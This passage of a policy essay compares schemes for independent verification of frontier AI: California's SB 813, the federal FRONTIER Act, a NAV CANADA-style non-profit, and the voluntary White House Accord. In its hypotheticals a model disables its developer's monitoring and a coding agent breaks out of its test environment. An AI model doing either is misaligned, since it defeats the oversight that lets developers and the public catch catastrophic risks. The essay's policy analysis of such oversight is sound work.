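The IVOs, the higher tier, are supposed to fill that gap. Under SB 813, the agency will designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the right measurements. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, technologies and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether applicants employ qualified people and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates if the amount doesn't depend on the result. To help write the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

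Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding, but it does not have to report what it found at any particular developer. The state may therefore never learn that one of its designated verifiers has discovered a serious problem.

SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or selling an AI system. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Auditors don't need the IVO designation to work in California either. The two laws make registration compulsory, but only for people who sell covered audits.

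On September 18 Newsom brought some of the dates forward in Executive Order N-9-26.

| Step | Date in the law | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and application requirements for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | No change |

Accounts of the order differ on the date for key work on the register. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives December 1, 2027, while Mondaq gives that date in its list of deadlines but May 1 in its main discussion.

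### From an option to a requirement

The order also asked experts whether California should go further, for example by placing IVOs inside frontier laboratories or having them verify the safety documents that developers already file with the state. It imposed none of these measures (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Hadfield, who co-wrote the original market proposal, was one of the four experts who advised on the answer, which gave her a chance to influence the law directly.

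The resulting report, published in November, proposes ending the voluntary approach. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. That would close the gap in SB 813, which allows verifiers to share findings only with their clients.

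The report also asks the state to consider assigning verifiers to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assignment would remove much of the temptation to be lenient, but developers would no longer choose their verifiers, and those choices are supposed to reward better methods. Verifiers would have to compete for the state's approval instead, which could still encourage good work if officials gave more assignments to verifiers whose tests found more problems. Officials would again need to be able to recognize a good test.

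None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and the prospects look fairly good. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to follow through, that the speaker of the Assembly calls AI safety a top priority, and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses. Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks a court challenge is a bigger threat to it than a federal law overriding the state's rules.

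### Other states

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's September laws by requiring audits of frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the frontier laws of California and New York, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Measures in Virginia and Connecticut provide only for studying or piloting independent verification, so they do not require developers to hire a verifier.

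The market that Clark and Hadfield proposed needs more than an audit requirement. Such a requirement guarantees that auditors will have clients, but unless the state also decides who is fit to audit, a developer can satisfy the law by hiring the least demanding firm that qualifies. California's laws have the opposite weakness, since they will identify qualified verifiers without guaranteeing them clients.

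### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers of developer

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would provide verifiers with both clients and licenses. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would supervise them. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training, and sorts the developers of such models into tiers by size. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

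| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
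| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The annual auditor would check whether a company has kept to its own safety framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The auditor would need relevant experience but no license. Suppose a developer promises to test its models for cyber risks once a year and does so, but releases a new model every two months. The developer would probably pass the audit, but a competent IVO should object.

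The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which protects small companies from rules meant for the largest ones. But if training keeps getting cheaper, as Ball expects, a company might build a very dangerous model for far less than $10 billion. That company would stay outside the top tier, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to include it.

### What the verifier has to judge

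The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An IVO must decide whether the company's precautions are adequate, which under the bill means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

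This standard gives verifiers wide discretion. For example, a model might speed up cancer research considerably but carry a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. A verifier has to estimate both the benefit and the danger, then weigh them with no statutory rule for how much benefit justifies how much danger. Two careful verifiers could agree on every experimental result and still reach opposite conclusions because one valued the research more.

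In the original theory, government decides how much risk is acceptable and verifiers compete over how to measure it. Under the bill, verifiers would also help decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers could shop for one whose values suited them. The Under Secretary could limit this problem by regulation, since the bill requires minimum standards for frameworks and assessments within 180 days of enactment. But if those standards are vague, verifiers will compete partly on how much risk they consider acceptable.

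### Applying for a license

Every applicant would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must set out the applicant's benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and how it will update its methods as models and companies change. It must also name any subcontractors and describe the qualifications of the people who will do the work. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts in particular risks could advise on the decision.

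The bill therefore goes further than SB 813, which has the agency review applicants' methods but doesn't require developers to use the bodies it designates. The bill also puts a heavy burden on the Department of Commerce, whose testing office, CAISI, is already underfunded. However, the outside panels could help the department judge the plans.

The bill makes most use of the case for competition in its rules on updating methods. It ties a license to the verifier's plan for keeping pace with the technology and makes obsolete methods a ground for revocation. Each verifier would have to keep improving its tests even if its clients were happy with the old ones.

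An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it. This may be important in a field with few experts. For example, a small group that is excellent at testing for cyber risks could contribute without hiring people to review a company's governance. The group would still have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

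### Access to the developer

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else the assessment reasonably requires. The duty also covers models the company uses only internally. The company could impose only narrow confidentiality and security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If it materially limited the verifier's access, the verifier would have to describe the limit in its report.

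A large developer's annual auditor would have a weaker position than an IVO. Both get access to records and staff, but the developer may stop the auditor from copying or removing documents, restrict its note-taking and require it to work on the company's premises. Similar restrictions on an IVO would have to be narrowly tailored, which is a stricter test.

A developer that refused an IVO the required access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. This differs greatly from the Hugging Face inquiry, in which OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. But a company with billions in revenue might find the fine cheaper than disclosing something that would delay a major product. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would be harder for a developer to avoid by paying.

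### One assessment, day by day

An IVO would choose how often to report, but could not leave more than six months between reports. Suppose it delivers a report on March 1 (day 0). It has found that the company fails to monitor about a tenth of the work its AI agents do internally. It recommends monitoring all of this work before the company lets the agents edit the code that trains its next model.

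The IVO sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer gets no official period to answer the findings before the government sees them, unlike in Google's proposal. A responsible officer at the IVO must sign the report and certify, among other things, that it omits nothing material.

The developer has until day 14, March 15, to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do. In this example it promises complete monitoring by the end of June but plans to give the agents access to the training code in April.

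The IVO has seven days after receiving the developer's response to give a signed opinion on whether it is adequate, so the opinion is due by March 22 if the developer used all its time. The IVO concludes that the response is inadequate because the agents would spend more than two months working on the training code with incomplete monitoring.

By day 30, March 31, the developer files a post-assessment report with the Under Secretary. The report must include the developer's safety framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion of the developer's response. By the same day, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment. Officials who think the redactions are too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review them. The bill does not require the developer to publish the IVO's later opinion, so the public might learn about the monitoring gap without learning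 that the IVO had rejected the proposed remedy.

The developer has now met every deadline and still intends to go ahead in April. The penalties in the bill's verification section apply to failures such as denying access, missing a filing or misrepresenting the facts, but they do not expressly apply to a company that openly declines to follow its verifier's advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might make some corrections compulsory. Whether a developer has to act on an ordinary assessment would depend largely on those rules.

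The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, to check whether the developer had made the corrections or to reproduce the original findings. A different IVO from the developer's usual one could do this work. Regularly using other IVOs in this way would give officials comparisons between verifiers that developers have no reason to pay for, and would show which methods were missing problems.

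### New dangers between reports

Frontier AI can change a lot in six months, so the bill also has a faster procedure. Suppose the IVO in the example learns in May that an updated model can disable the company's monitoring. If the IVO determines that its earlier conclusions no longer hold, it must send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has seven more to judge the response. The developer must file both the response and the IVO's judgment with the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report.

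If the IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at the latest. The Secretary, but not the IVO, could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as officials served it on the developer.

However, the 72 hours begin only when the verifier makes its determination, and the bill sets no deadline for that. A cautious IVO could spend weeks confirming a frightening result first. Some delay is reasonable, because a false alarm could shut down a valuable product and destroy trust in the verifier. But an IVO that depends on the developer's fees would also have a financial reason to keep testing. Clear rules on how much evidence a referral requires would help with both problems.

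### Whether there would be a market

Probably fewer than a dozen companies would qualify as very large frontier developers. Each would need only one IVO, and a thorough assessment requires rare and expensive experts. The market might therefore support only a handful of verifiers, which would limit competition. Some might have a single client, which they could hardly afford to lose. If one of two verifiers closed, the other would have a monopoly without the public duties and close supervision that a body like FINRA has.

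The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated some of this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on how many licensed IVOs there were, how independent they were, whether they could meet demand and what kept others from entering. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, which should make firms less afraid to enter the business. Demand could grow if California made verification compulsory as well, particularly if one assessment could satisfy both governments. SB 813 already encourages the state to accept audits that developers obtained under substantially similar requirements.

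A shortage of verifiers would also delay the start of oversight. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on work, or 90 days after they reached the top tier, whichever came later. If no applicant qualified, or the department was slow to decide, the duty would not begin. The annual compliance audits would still take place, but they would not test whether the companies' safety frameworks were adequate.

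As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted the bill. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and many of their candidates campaigned on AI, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that the states may move faster than Congress.

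## A non-profit corporation funded and governed by its users

A small market for licensed verifiers could become an unplanned monopoly. When Canada moved air traffic control out of government, it planned for a single provider because rival controllers cannot safely direct planes through the same airspace. NAV CANADA, a private non-profit, has run the whole civil system since November 1996. Airlines and other aircraft operators fund it through user fees that cover the cost of the service, and they elect some of its directors.

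NAV CANADA guides aircraft, and a government department regulates its safety, so it is not an oversight body. Its constitution is relevant to AI because it lets competing companies share an essential service that none of them controls.

### Why the government, airlines and unions agreed

Before 1996, the federal transport department, Transport Canada, ran air traffic control, and the service competed for money with health care and social security. Government purchasing rules added an estimated 25% to 50% to the price of major systems. A tax on airline tickets paid for most of the service but almost never covered its full cost.

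The government wanted to stop covering the shortfall. The airlines expected to pay the whole cost eventually, if only through higher ticket taxes, so they wanted a say in how the money was spent. They opposed the government's first plan, a corporation wholly owned by the state. The unions accepted a private company more easily because it would have no profit-seeking investors and would reserve board seats for labor.

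NAV CANADA paid C$1.5 billion for the system, using bank credit. Canada's auditor general thought the price was far too low, because an outside estimate a year earlier was more than 50% higher. Both the company and Transport Canada disputed that estimate, according to *Air Traffic Control* (2005), a review of foreign providers by the US Government Accountability Office.

NAV CANADA is a non-share capital corporation, so it puts any surplus into equipment or lower charges. This made its monopoly acceptable to the airlines, since a monopolist with shareholders would have a reason to overcharge. But it also has no shareholders to absorb a loss. When revenue falls, the corporation has to cut costs, borrow or raise its charges, and its users eventually repay whatever it borrows.

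### Five members and fifteen directors

The corporation has five members. Four represent the federal government, the airlines, general aviation (private and business flying) and the unions. The fifth, called the director member, acts for the board as a whole. NAV CANADA's *Corporate Governance* lists how many directors each member elects.

| Who chooses | Directors |
|---|---|
| Airlines | 4 |
| Federal government | 3 |
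| Unions | 2 |
| General aviation | 1 |
| Director member | 4 |
| The board (the chief executive) | 1 |

Aircraft operators choose only five of the 15 directors, so "governed by its users" somewhat overstates their power. Airlines elect four directors, who would need four more votes for a majority. Owners of private aircraft have even less influence, partly because they declined a seat when the corporation began, seeing a conflict of interest. A business aviation association now fills the single general aviation seat.

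Under the by-laws, the board cannot include politicians, government employees, or directors or employees of any organization with a material interest as a supplier or customer of the system, such as an airline. Directors serve terms of up to three years, and no more than 12 years in total. In practice, the members tend to choose people who used to work in their field. In 2017, the four directors chosen by the airlines were three former airline chief executives and a former vice-president, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Governance of a Nonprofit ATC Provider* (2017). The unions chose a lawyer and an official from a nurses' union.

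All directors owe their duty to the corporation, even where its interests conflict with those of the group that elected them. Suppose the airlines have a bad year and want to put off replacing an old radar to keep charges down. A director elected by the airlines may vote for the delay only if it is good for the air navigation system. Without this rule, board meetings could become negotiations among customers over who pays, and nobody would have a duty to think about equipment the system will need in ten years.

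The duty is hard to enforce, because a former airline executive can sincerely believe that whatever helps airlines helps the system. The balance of seats probably does more to protect the corporation. The members can't change that balance freely, because the transport minister must approve any amendment to the founding document and to certain by-laws.

### How the corporation sets a charge

The Government of Canada's *Civil Air Navigation Services Commercialization Act* (1996) bars NAV CANADA from setting charges that, on reasonable projections, would bring in more than it needs. Its needs include running costs, debt payments, depreciation, reasonable reserves and the money required to keep a suitable credit rating. The corporation must publish its method for calculating charges. It may not favor one Canadian airline over another, or charge more for services at designated remote locations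 than for similar services elsewhere. It also may not structure charges in a way that would encourage pilots to fly less safely to save money.

In May 2026 NAV CANADA projected costs of C$1,951 million for the year starting in September, according to its *Details and Principles Regarding Proposed Revised Service Charges* (2026). Other income, such as technology sales, would cover C$23 million, leaving C$1,928 million to recover through charges. Existing charges would have brought in about C$1,839 million, C$89 million less than needed.

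For the coming year, the company planned to raise C$37 million of the gap from users and let its rate stabilization account absorb the other C$52 million. The account records surpluses from good years and shortfalls from bad ones, which the company later returns to users or recovers from them through its charges. The average increase in charges was 1.92%, including a temporary charge for pandemic losses.

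The company posted its proposal on May 22 and took comments from users until July 24. NAV CANADA's *Announcement of Revised Service Charges* (2026) followed on August 14, and most of the new charges took effect on September 1. For 30 days after the company filed the announcement, users could appeal to the Canadian Transportation Agency, a federal regulator. The agency must decide an appeal within 60 days, or 90 in special circumstances, and no one can appeal its decision. The agency cannot suspend the charge while it considers an appeal, but it must cancel the charge and order refunds if it finds that the company broke a charging principle.

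These appeals are narrow in scope. Users can argue that the company broke a charging principle, mishandled the notice or announcement, or set a charge that would raise more than it had proposed. They have no clear way to argue that it spent the money badly, so they depend on the directors they elect to oversee spending. Passengers, who pay much of the cost through their fares, cannot appeal because the law defines a user as an aircraft operator.

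### What the corporation cannot stop doing

The act gives NAV CANADA a monopoly over most of its work and, in return, requires it to serve every user. At the start, it had to match the services the government had provided. It can change those services, but it must give 60 days' notice of any change likely to affect many users materially.

Remote communities have stronger protection, because some depend on air travel and bring in little revenue. If the corporation wants to cut a designated northern or remote service, the province or users who account for at least a third of the revenue at the nearest airfield can object within 45 days. If either objects, the cut needs the transport minister's approval, and if the minister refuses, the corporation bears the loss. The federal cabinet can also order new services for remote places or national security, but the government must cover the net cost.

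During a strike, the corporation must keep serving air ambulances, firefighting aircraft, search and rescue, and flights to designated remote places. It can be fined up to C$100,000 for each day it fails. If the corporation neglects its basic duty to provide services, anyone can ask a court to order it to comply.

Safety regulation stayed with the government. Transport Canada sets the requirements, licenses controllers and audits the company. NAV CANADA must measure and report its own results, and show through a risk assessment that its operations will remain safe after any change. The minister can order it to maintain or increase services on safety grounds. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought separating regulation from operations had strengthened regulation, because an agency that regulates a service it also operates has reasons to be lenient.

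After the separation, many of Transport Canada's safety staff left for NAV CANADA, and for six months the regulator had too few people to carry out inspections on time. A supervisor of AI testing could also lose staff if the private body it supervised paid much better, as supporters of such bodies want.

### Safety and cost since 1996

GAO looked at five providers, in Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand and Britain. Its staff visited each country, interviewed officials, executives, unions and airlines, and collected the providers' own figures. They chose the five to illustrate different kinds of ownership, so the results may not hold for the rest of the 38 countries that had made similar changes. GAO found that records from before the changes were generally too poor to compare with later performance.

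Within these limits the results were good. Safety stayed the same or improved at all five providers. In Canada, the rate at which planes came closer together than the rules allow fell from 0.96 per 100,000 flights handled in 1999–2000 to 0.79 in 2003–04. The first figure dates from three years after NAV CANADA took over, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of the change of ownership itself.

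NAV CANADA reported a rate of 0.52 in 2016. In fiscal 2025 the rate was 0.7, still better than the benchmark the company uses, according to AVweb's *ATC Privatization, Again?*. If the company counted the same way throughout, safety improved for many years and has since declined slightly. AVweb also cautions that better technology, training and oversight have improved safety under both government and commercial management.

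GAO reported that NAV CANADA had cut 1,100 mostly administrative jobs, or 17% of its workforce. The company estimated that airlines paid 20% less in charges than they had in ticket taxes. New equipment also arrived faster. One type of radar installation that had taken the government six years and about C$18 million took NAV CANADA six months and about C$6 million. Owners of small planes did less well, since many had previously paid only fuel tax and now owed a low annual fee.

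In a more recent comparison, the Reason Foundation, a think tank that wants the US to copy Canada, estimates that the American system's costs were 8% to 34% higher than NAV CANADA's between 2009 and 2023, according to View from the Wing's *America Keeps Throwing Billions At Broken Air Traffic Control*. These are presumably costs per unit of traffic, as the American system is many times larger. By 2009 all 42 Canadian control towers tracked flights on electronic displays instead of paper strips. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both runs and regulates American air traffic control, had equipped only 17 towers with such displays by April 2026.

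The difference in size makes any such comparison difficult. The American controllers' union responded to GAO's findings by saying that controllers in Cleveland alone handled more flights a year than all of Canada (AIN, *GAO, NATCA Spar over Privatized ATC*, 2006).

GAO's sample also provides little support for the non-profit form in particular. Governments fully owned three of the five providers, and those three did well too. All five charged users directly, could borrow for large projects and answered to a separate safety regulator. Those shared features are a more likely explanation for the good results than the absence of shareholders.

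### What happens when the users stop flying

Revenue from user fees falls when traffic does, while most of the cost of air traffic control stays the same. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, NAV CANADA had saved up to US$66 million in its stabilization account. By 2003, after the attacks and the SARS epidemic, the account was US$97 million in deficit. The company cut costs and raised its charges when airlines could least afford them. GAO noted that the company could raise charges without negotiating with the airlines, and the Canadian Transportation Agency rejected an appeal from some of them.

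The pandemic in 2020 caused a longer and deeper fall in traffic. NAV CANADA raised its charges then too, but only enough to satisfy its lenders and borrow more. The rest of the loss went into the stabilization account, and users are still paying it off. The company reduced the shortfall by C$115 million in fiscal 2025, to C$60 million, but it had risen to C$98 million by May 2026 (NAV CANADA, 2026). A temporary surcharge on takeoffs and landings should recover the remaining pandemic losses by August 2028. An airline that started up in 2025 is therefore helping to replace revenue that NAV CANADA lost when other airlines flew less in 2020.

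Staffing has been slower to recover. Controllers need 18 to 30 months of training, so a gap in recruitment causes shortages years later. Over the Canada Day weekend in 2025, a controller shortage in Vancouver contributed to more than 200 delayed flights and 23 cancellations. In May 2026 the company was still about 200 controllers short, with roughly 2,100 on staff, according to CP24's *Nav Canada faces air controller shortage as travel season dawns* (2026). It rehired more than 50 retired controllers, paid staff extra for busy shifts and restricted time off during peak periods. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, called this "scraping the barrel" in Global News' *NAV Canada ‘scraping the barrel’ to prevent flight disruptions, says expert* and warned that it could damage relations with the unions.

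The measures seem to have worked for now. By November the shortage was down to about 170, and delays due to staffing and airspace bottlenecks had fallen 85% from the previous summer, according to CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026). The US and Europe have proportionally larger shortages, so the Canadian model is unlikely to be the main cause of Canada's.

The effect on safety is less clear. Canada recorded 639 runway incursions in 2024, the most ever. An incursion means a plane, vehicle or person was on or near a runway when it should not have been. High-risk cases have averaged about one a year since 2018, fewer than in the previous decade. But the chairman of Canada's Transportation Safety Board called the overall trend concerning and blamed it partly on the shortage of controllers.

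### Britain's version has shareholders

Britain instead sold part of its provider, National Air Traffic Services (NATS), to a group of seven airlines in 2001. After a later refinancing, the government held 49% of the shares, the airlines 42%, the staff 5% and an airport company 4%. Because NATS has owners who can profit from a monopoly, Britain's aviation regulator caps its prices for five years at a time. NAV CANADA has no such cap and only has to follow its charging principles.

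The airlines put up about US$112 million of their own money and borrowed the rest of the US$1.4 billion they paid for NATS. The company therefore had a lot of debt when air travel slumped in late 2001. About 95% of its costs were fixed, and it earned 44% of its revenue from North American flights, which made up only 14% of its traffic. Revenue fell 15%, and by early 2002 NATS was close to insolvency. Banks, shareholders and the government had to provide more money. The regulator then changed the rules so that charges rise automatically when traffic drops far enough, which shifted part of the risk to the airlines.

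When a downturn hit NATS, its users and shareholders shared the loss. Like NATS, NAV CANADA had borrowed to buy its system, but it had a reserve and could raise its charges without waiting for a regulator. The two cases show that a body with mostly fixed costs needs savings or a guaranteed income before its first bad year, but they don't show that one form of ownership is safer in general.

### The American bills

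Members of Congress have tried to copy the Canadian model. The House transportation committee passed a bill to do so in 2016, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Air traffic control privatization is long overdue*. The committee's chairman, Bill Shuster, introduced another in 2017 that would have moved air traffic control to a non-profit American Air Navigation Services Corporation and left the FAA to regulate safety. President Trump supported the approach that year, but neither bill became law.

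Much of the dispute was about control of the board, which critics expected the large airlines to dominate. The 2016 bill gave major passenger airlines four seats. The 2017 bill gave them one of 13, and cargo and regional airlines one each. Seven seats would have gone to the government, general aviation, business aviation, controllers, airports and pilots. These ten directors would have chosen two others and the chief executive. Like Canada's directors, the directors would have owed their duty only to the corporation.

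This was a more even balance than Canada's, but it did not win over the owners of small planes. General aviation groups have long opposed privatization because they fear higher costs and less access to the airspace. American taxpayers and airline passengers now cover much of the system's cost, so these groups could end up paying more. A single seat on the board would let them take part in decisions but not block them.

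The debate returned in November 2026, after a communications failure grounded flights across the US. The Cato Institute's *Trump Wants $50 Billion for Aviation, Congress Should Privatize Air Traffic Control* again urged Congress to follow Canada. The administration instead asked for US$50.1 billion more for the FAA, including US$30.1 billion for air traffic control.

### Which AI functions could work this way

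Very few people have proposed this form for AI. The clearest example is AICID, a registry that Vidal and Monperrus propose for AI systems that write scientific papers. They modeled it on another registry, not on NAV CANADA, so the case for applying the Canadian model to AI rests mostly on analogy.

The analogy works best for services that many organizations need but would find wasteful to build separately, such as a secure testing facility. To measure whether a model can break into a corporate network, for example, testers need isolated computers, realistic targets and staff who can keep the results secret. A non-profit could own the facility and rent it to developers, verifiers and government agencies, and each group would elect some of the directors. Small verifiers would benefit most because they could enter the market without building their own laboratory. That might ease the shortage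 of verifiers that threatens the FRONTIER Act's scheme.

The facility would run tests, and a public agency would decide what results are acceptable. In Canada, a company similarly guides planes while a government department sets safety requirements. Nguyen and colleagues make much the same distinction when they limit what industry money may pay for.

An incident database is harder because every developer would like to learn from its rivals' accidents but has reason to hide its own. If reporting is voluntary, the database will miss many of the most embarrassing cases, which are often the most useful. A user-governed body could store and analyze the reports, and companies might trust it with confidential details more than they would trust a government office, but a law would still have to require them to report.

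Registries such as AICID, which would identify AI authors, fit the model better. AICID is inspired by ORCID, a non-profit that has issued more than 25 million identifiers to human researchers. Vidal and Monperrus would require each AI author to be linked to at least one person's ORCID record, so that a journal that finds invented data in a paper knows whom to contact. The publishers and universities that would fund the registry want accurate records because they suffer when fabricated authors inflate citation counts or get through peer review. The operators of AI authors may prefer to stay anonymous, but the registry would not depend on their fees.

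The proposal also has a protection that NAV CANADA's users lack. The registry's software and data would be open to anyone, so if its board favored one group, the other members could copy them and start a new registry. Being able to copy them would also help preserve the identifiers if the organization ran out of money.

However, AICID would also do some regulating. It would settle disputes over identifiers and enforce disclosure rules on operators, and no public agency would supervise it. Operators would decide whether a new model needs a new identifier, so one identifier could cover several different systems over time. These weaknesses are tolerable in a registry of scientific authors but would be serious in a registry of frontier models, where a developer could use an old identifier to pass off a much more capable system as one that officials already knew.

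### Where the likeness fails

Giving users control of a service improves it only if they want it to be good. An airline wants good air traffic control because bad control can destroy its planes and kill its passengers. A developer has a weaker interest in rigorous testing, which can delay a profitable release, and people who never used the model may suffer most of the harm if a test misses something. If a user-governed body decided whether models were safe enough to release, companies that gain from a lenient answer would have a say in the decision. This is less of a concern if the users are hospitals, banks or insurers that buy AI systems, since undetected faults would harm them.

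Airlines can also judge the service fairly quickly, because delays, costs and near misses show up every month. An AI testing facility could look efficient for years while its methods missed a rare but catastrophic capability. Its directors would hear from those who elect them about slow tests and high prices, but much less about undetected dangers.

Airlines that fly in Canada have to pay NAV CANADA, which can ask a court to let it seize the planes of any that don't. Banks lend to the company because this income is reliable. A voluntary AI testing body would depend on perhaps a dozen large developers, any of which could build its own laboratory and stop paying. The threat to leave would give a large developer more influence than its board seats would. A law requiring developers to use the facility would remove that threat, but developers would then need protections against overcharging like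 Canada's, including a public body to hear appeals.

A legal monopoly would also be harder to justify for AI than for air traffic control. Planes that share the same sky need a single controller, but several laboratories can test the same model, and they may catch each other's mistakes. A shared AI facility could still reduce duplication without NAV CANADA's exclusive rights, and verifiers who distrusted its methods could use their own.

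## Voluntary review by auditors the companies choose

A developer can arrange outside review without waiting for Congress to create a regulator or license reviewers. It picks a reviewer, signs a contract and opens its records. Supporters of this approach think developers already have enough reason to do so, because a model that misbehaves drives away customers and invites lawsuits and new laws. On September 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model after it failed the company's internal safety tests (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). This is evidence that a developer will sometimes restrain itself, but it doesn't show that a developer would act on an outside reviewer's findings.

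The case against licensing reviewers is stronger. Because the best review methods are still unknown, a licensing agency might reject the better reviewers, or it might choose reviewers for political reasons. According to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), Trump administration officials have distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate frontier models. Many of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slower AI development. David Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If such officials issued licenses, they could reject competent evaluators because of the evaluators' views. Without licensing, developers can still hire those evaluators, although a developer that wants to please the White House may choose not to.

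There is also a practical argument for a voluntary scheme, which is that the Trump administration may back no other kind. ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Sriram Krishnan, then leaving his post as a White House adviser, said Trump would never support a formal licensing regime, according to Zvi's *AI #176 Part 2*. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Trump considers self-regulation enough because the Justice Department and the FBI stand behind it. But prosecutors can act only if a law has been broken, and they usually do so after the harm has occurred.

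### The four layers of the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence began with Mark Zuckerberg, who discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner in September 2026 and then circulated a draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped gather support. On September 29, Trump signed the one-page document with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on it, but neither company signed.

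Each company is supposed to set up four layers of control. Suppose a coding agent under test breaks into a computer outside its test environment. The first layer, the company's monitoring, should detect this. The second, an internal team, checks whether the monitoring works and gets any faults repaired. The third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. The fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors, receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes the problem.

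The auditor checks only whether a company's controls work "as intended", according to the wording quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In practice, this means as the company intended. A company that monitors only a tenth of its agents' work could pass if that monitoring worked properly. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit has the same gap, though the Act's licensed verifiers would fill it for the largest developers.

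The Accord originally set no dates. It names no auditors and doesn't define independence. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers provides for telling the public or the government what the auditor found. Because the Accord sets no penalties, a company could ignore a damning report and remain a signatory in good standing.

Much of the Accord was not new. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made a similar pledge to the Biden administration. That pledge, published as the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, covered internal and external security testing. The board committee is probably the Accord's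 most useful addition, since directors who have received a written warning can't easily claim later that they knew nothing.

The law may also make the promises slightly more enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer would risk FTC action if it advertised an audit it never had. This power would not help against a developer that hired an undemanding auditor and described the audit truthfully.

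### The promised committee and the first deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He did not name its members or explain what powers they would have, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The closest thing to such a committee since then is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton that Trump announced on October 4. Its other leaders are the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the federal personnel office. Trump linked the group to the Accord, but nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the pledge, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

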